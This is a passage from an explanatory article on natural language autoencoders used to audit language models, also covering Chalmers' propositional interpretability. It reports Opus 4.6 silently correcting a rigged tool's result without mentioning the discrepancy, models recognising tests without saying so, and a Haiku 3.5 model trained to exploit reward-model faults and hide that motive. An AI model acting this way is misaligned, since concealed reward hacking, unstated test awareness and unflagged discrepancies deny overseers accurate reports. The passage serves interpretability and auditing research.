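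In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The text suggested the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method that traces influences through the network supported this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

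Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looks for signs that the model suspected a test without mentioning it. It takes 50 random words from each response and counts the response as "aware" if the autoencoder's text for any of them refers to a test. This happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

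These percentages don't measure how often the model believed it was in a test. With 50 chances per response, an error rate of 0.5% per word would make 22% of responses count as aware. The low figure for real conversations makes an error rate that high less likely, but a verbaliser that only detected the style of a benchmark would produce the same contrast. Such a verbaliser would also explain why the rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers reworded test questions to sound more natural. They got better evidence by changing the activations directly. In all six tests, pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised the rate and pushing them the other way lowered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

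Editing the verbaliser's text can also help show whether a model uses what the text describes. In a small experiment, Opus 4.6 received instructions that offered a reward for even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change had less effect. However, the setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through the public interface.

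### A model with a hidden motive

The method's hardest test was a version of the older Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. It tried to get higher scores by exploiting faults in reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. It had learned about 52 such faults, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the faults and to conceal that it was doing so.

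Another Claude model acted as the auditor and had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools. The autoencoder had an advantage because both of its halves began as copies of the model under investigation, whose weights already reflected the invented documents. The choice of layer also mattered, because text from a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the motive that connected them.

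### Good reconstruction from false text

The verbaliser makes many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project from the MATS research programme, reports that for Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a passage were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. The errors are often close to the truth. For example, when a passage was about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

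Those figures cover claims about the input, which anyone can check. Nobody can check claims about a model's reasoning in the same way, so the MATS project tested how closely accuracy and reconstruction go together. It trained two autoencoders on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their reconstruction scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims and 0.7% of the second's were accurate. The first autoencoder's accuracy had fallen from 21% during the training that improved its reconstruction.

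Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word is especially useful for reconstruction. When the researchers added a useless sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within the first 12% of training. So training seems to remove statements that are the same for every input, but it can keep false ones that vary with the input in a regular way. Qwen2.5-7B is small and the researchers used little data, so larger models may do better. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate than either of theirs even though its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, which also suggests that the score is a poor guide to whether summaries are true.

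### What free text finds and what it costs

Free text can combine familiar words into an idea that nobody had listed, such as "the user is secretly a native speaker of Russian", which few auditors would put on a list of concepts to test. Sparse autoencoders can also miss relevant concepts. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, they found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models.

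A verbaliser's text is harder to test than an explicit concept, however. The rule for "stable income" makes a prediction about every applicant, so an auditor can count misses and false alarms. A verbaliser may word the same idea differently each time or leave it out, and an omission is only weak evidence that the network did not represent the idea. In one case, Opus 4.6 stated that it suspected it was being tested, but the verbaliser's text for neighbouring words did not mention this. The verbaliser also produces about 500 tokens for each word examined, so covering every word of a long conversation is impractical.

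Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to write an explicit concept of test awareness before they could count cases of it. They counted references to a benchmark but not descriptions of a question's format. They put these conditions into a prompt for a grading model, whose verdicts agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. In the Russian case, a suggestion in free text similarly led to a specific claim about the training data that could have turned out to be false.

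### Whether a model believes it or wants it

The method flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations for test awareness, and both were about designing tests. The concept was active, but that doesn't show the model believed it was being tested.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a general argument of this kind, summarised in The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*. If the concept "war" is active in a system, we still don't know whether the system believes that a war is happening or is trying to bring one about. Similarly, a language model might believe that banks often deny loans to some racial group, or it might pursue that as a goal. Chalmers calls the study of such attitudes "propositional interpretability", because believing, doubting and wanting are attitudes to a whole proposition. He proposes keeping a log of them, which for a chess program might record the goal of winning,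 a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

Rules over concepts can express the difference if they name the attitude as well as its content:

```
believes(m, often_denied(g)).
wants(m, often_denied(g)).
does(m, A) :- wants(m, P), believes(m, causes(A, P)), not ab(A).
```

The top two lines contain the same proposition but have different consequences. According to the last line, a system normally does what it believes will bring about something it wants, so believing that a group is often denied loans does not by itself lead the system to deny anyone a loan. A weight can express doubt. For instance, an uncertain belief might have a credence of 0.5, while a firm one would have 0.95.

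Rules like these lead to tests, just as the rule for "stable income" did:

| Test | If the model only believes it | If the model wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Show it reliable figures that the group gets loans as often as others | it changes its estimate | it still favours denial |
| Offer a choice that affects only how often the group is denied | it has no preference | it chooses more denials |

A single decision doesn't reveal a model's goal, since different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same action. A model that rejects applicants from a particular group may have the goal of denying them, or it may have the goal of avoiding losses and a false belief that they rarely repay. If its goal is to avoid losses, it should approve a group member whose file contains an excellent repayment record.

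Grounding the words "believes" and "wants" in a network's activations is much harder. According to The Decoder, Chalmers draws on two principles: a state may represent something because the two reliably occur together, or because of how the system uses the state. A pattern that occurs whenever the topic is loan denials could be a belief or a goal, since both involve that topic. An auditor can tell which it is by looking at how the pattern affects what the system does. Chalmers finds that probes and similar tools have so far captured mainly states that resemble beliefs.

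A verbaliser that gets most names and details wrong may also be wrong when it writes that a model "believes" or "wants" something. An auditor who reads that a model "wants to avoid detection" therefore still has to test whether the model gives anything up to avoid detection.
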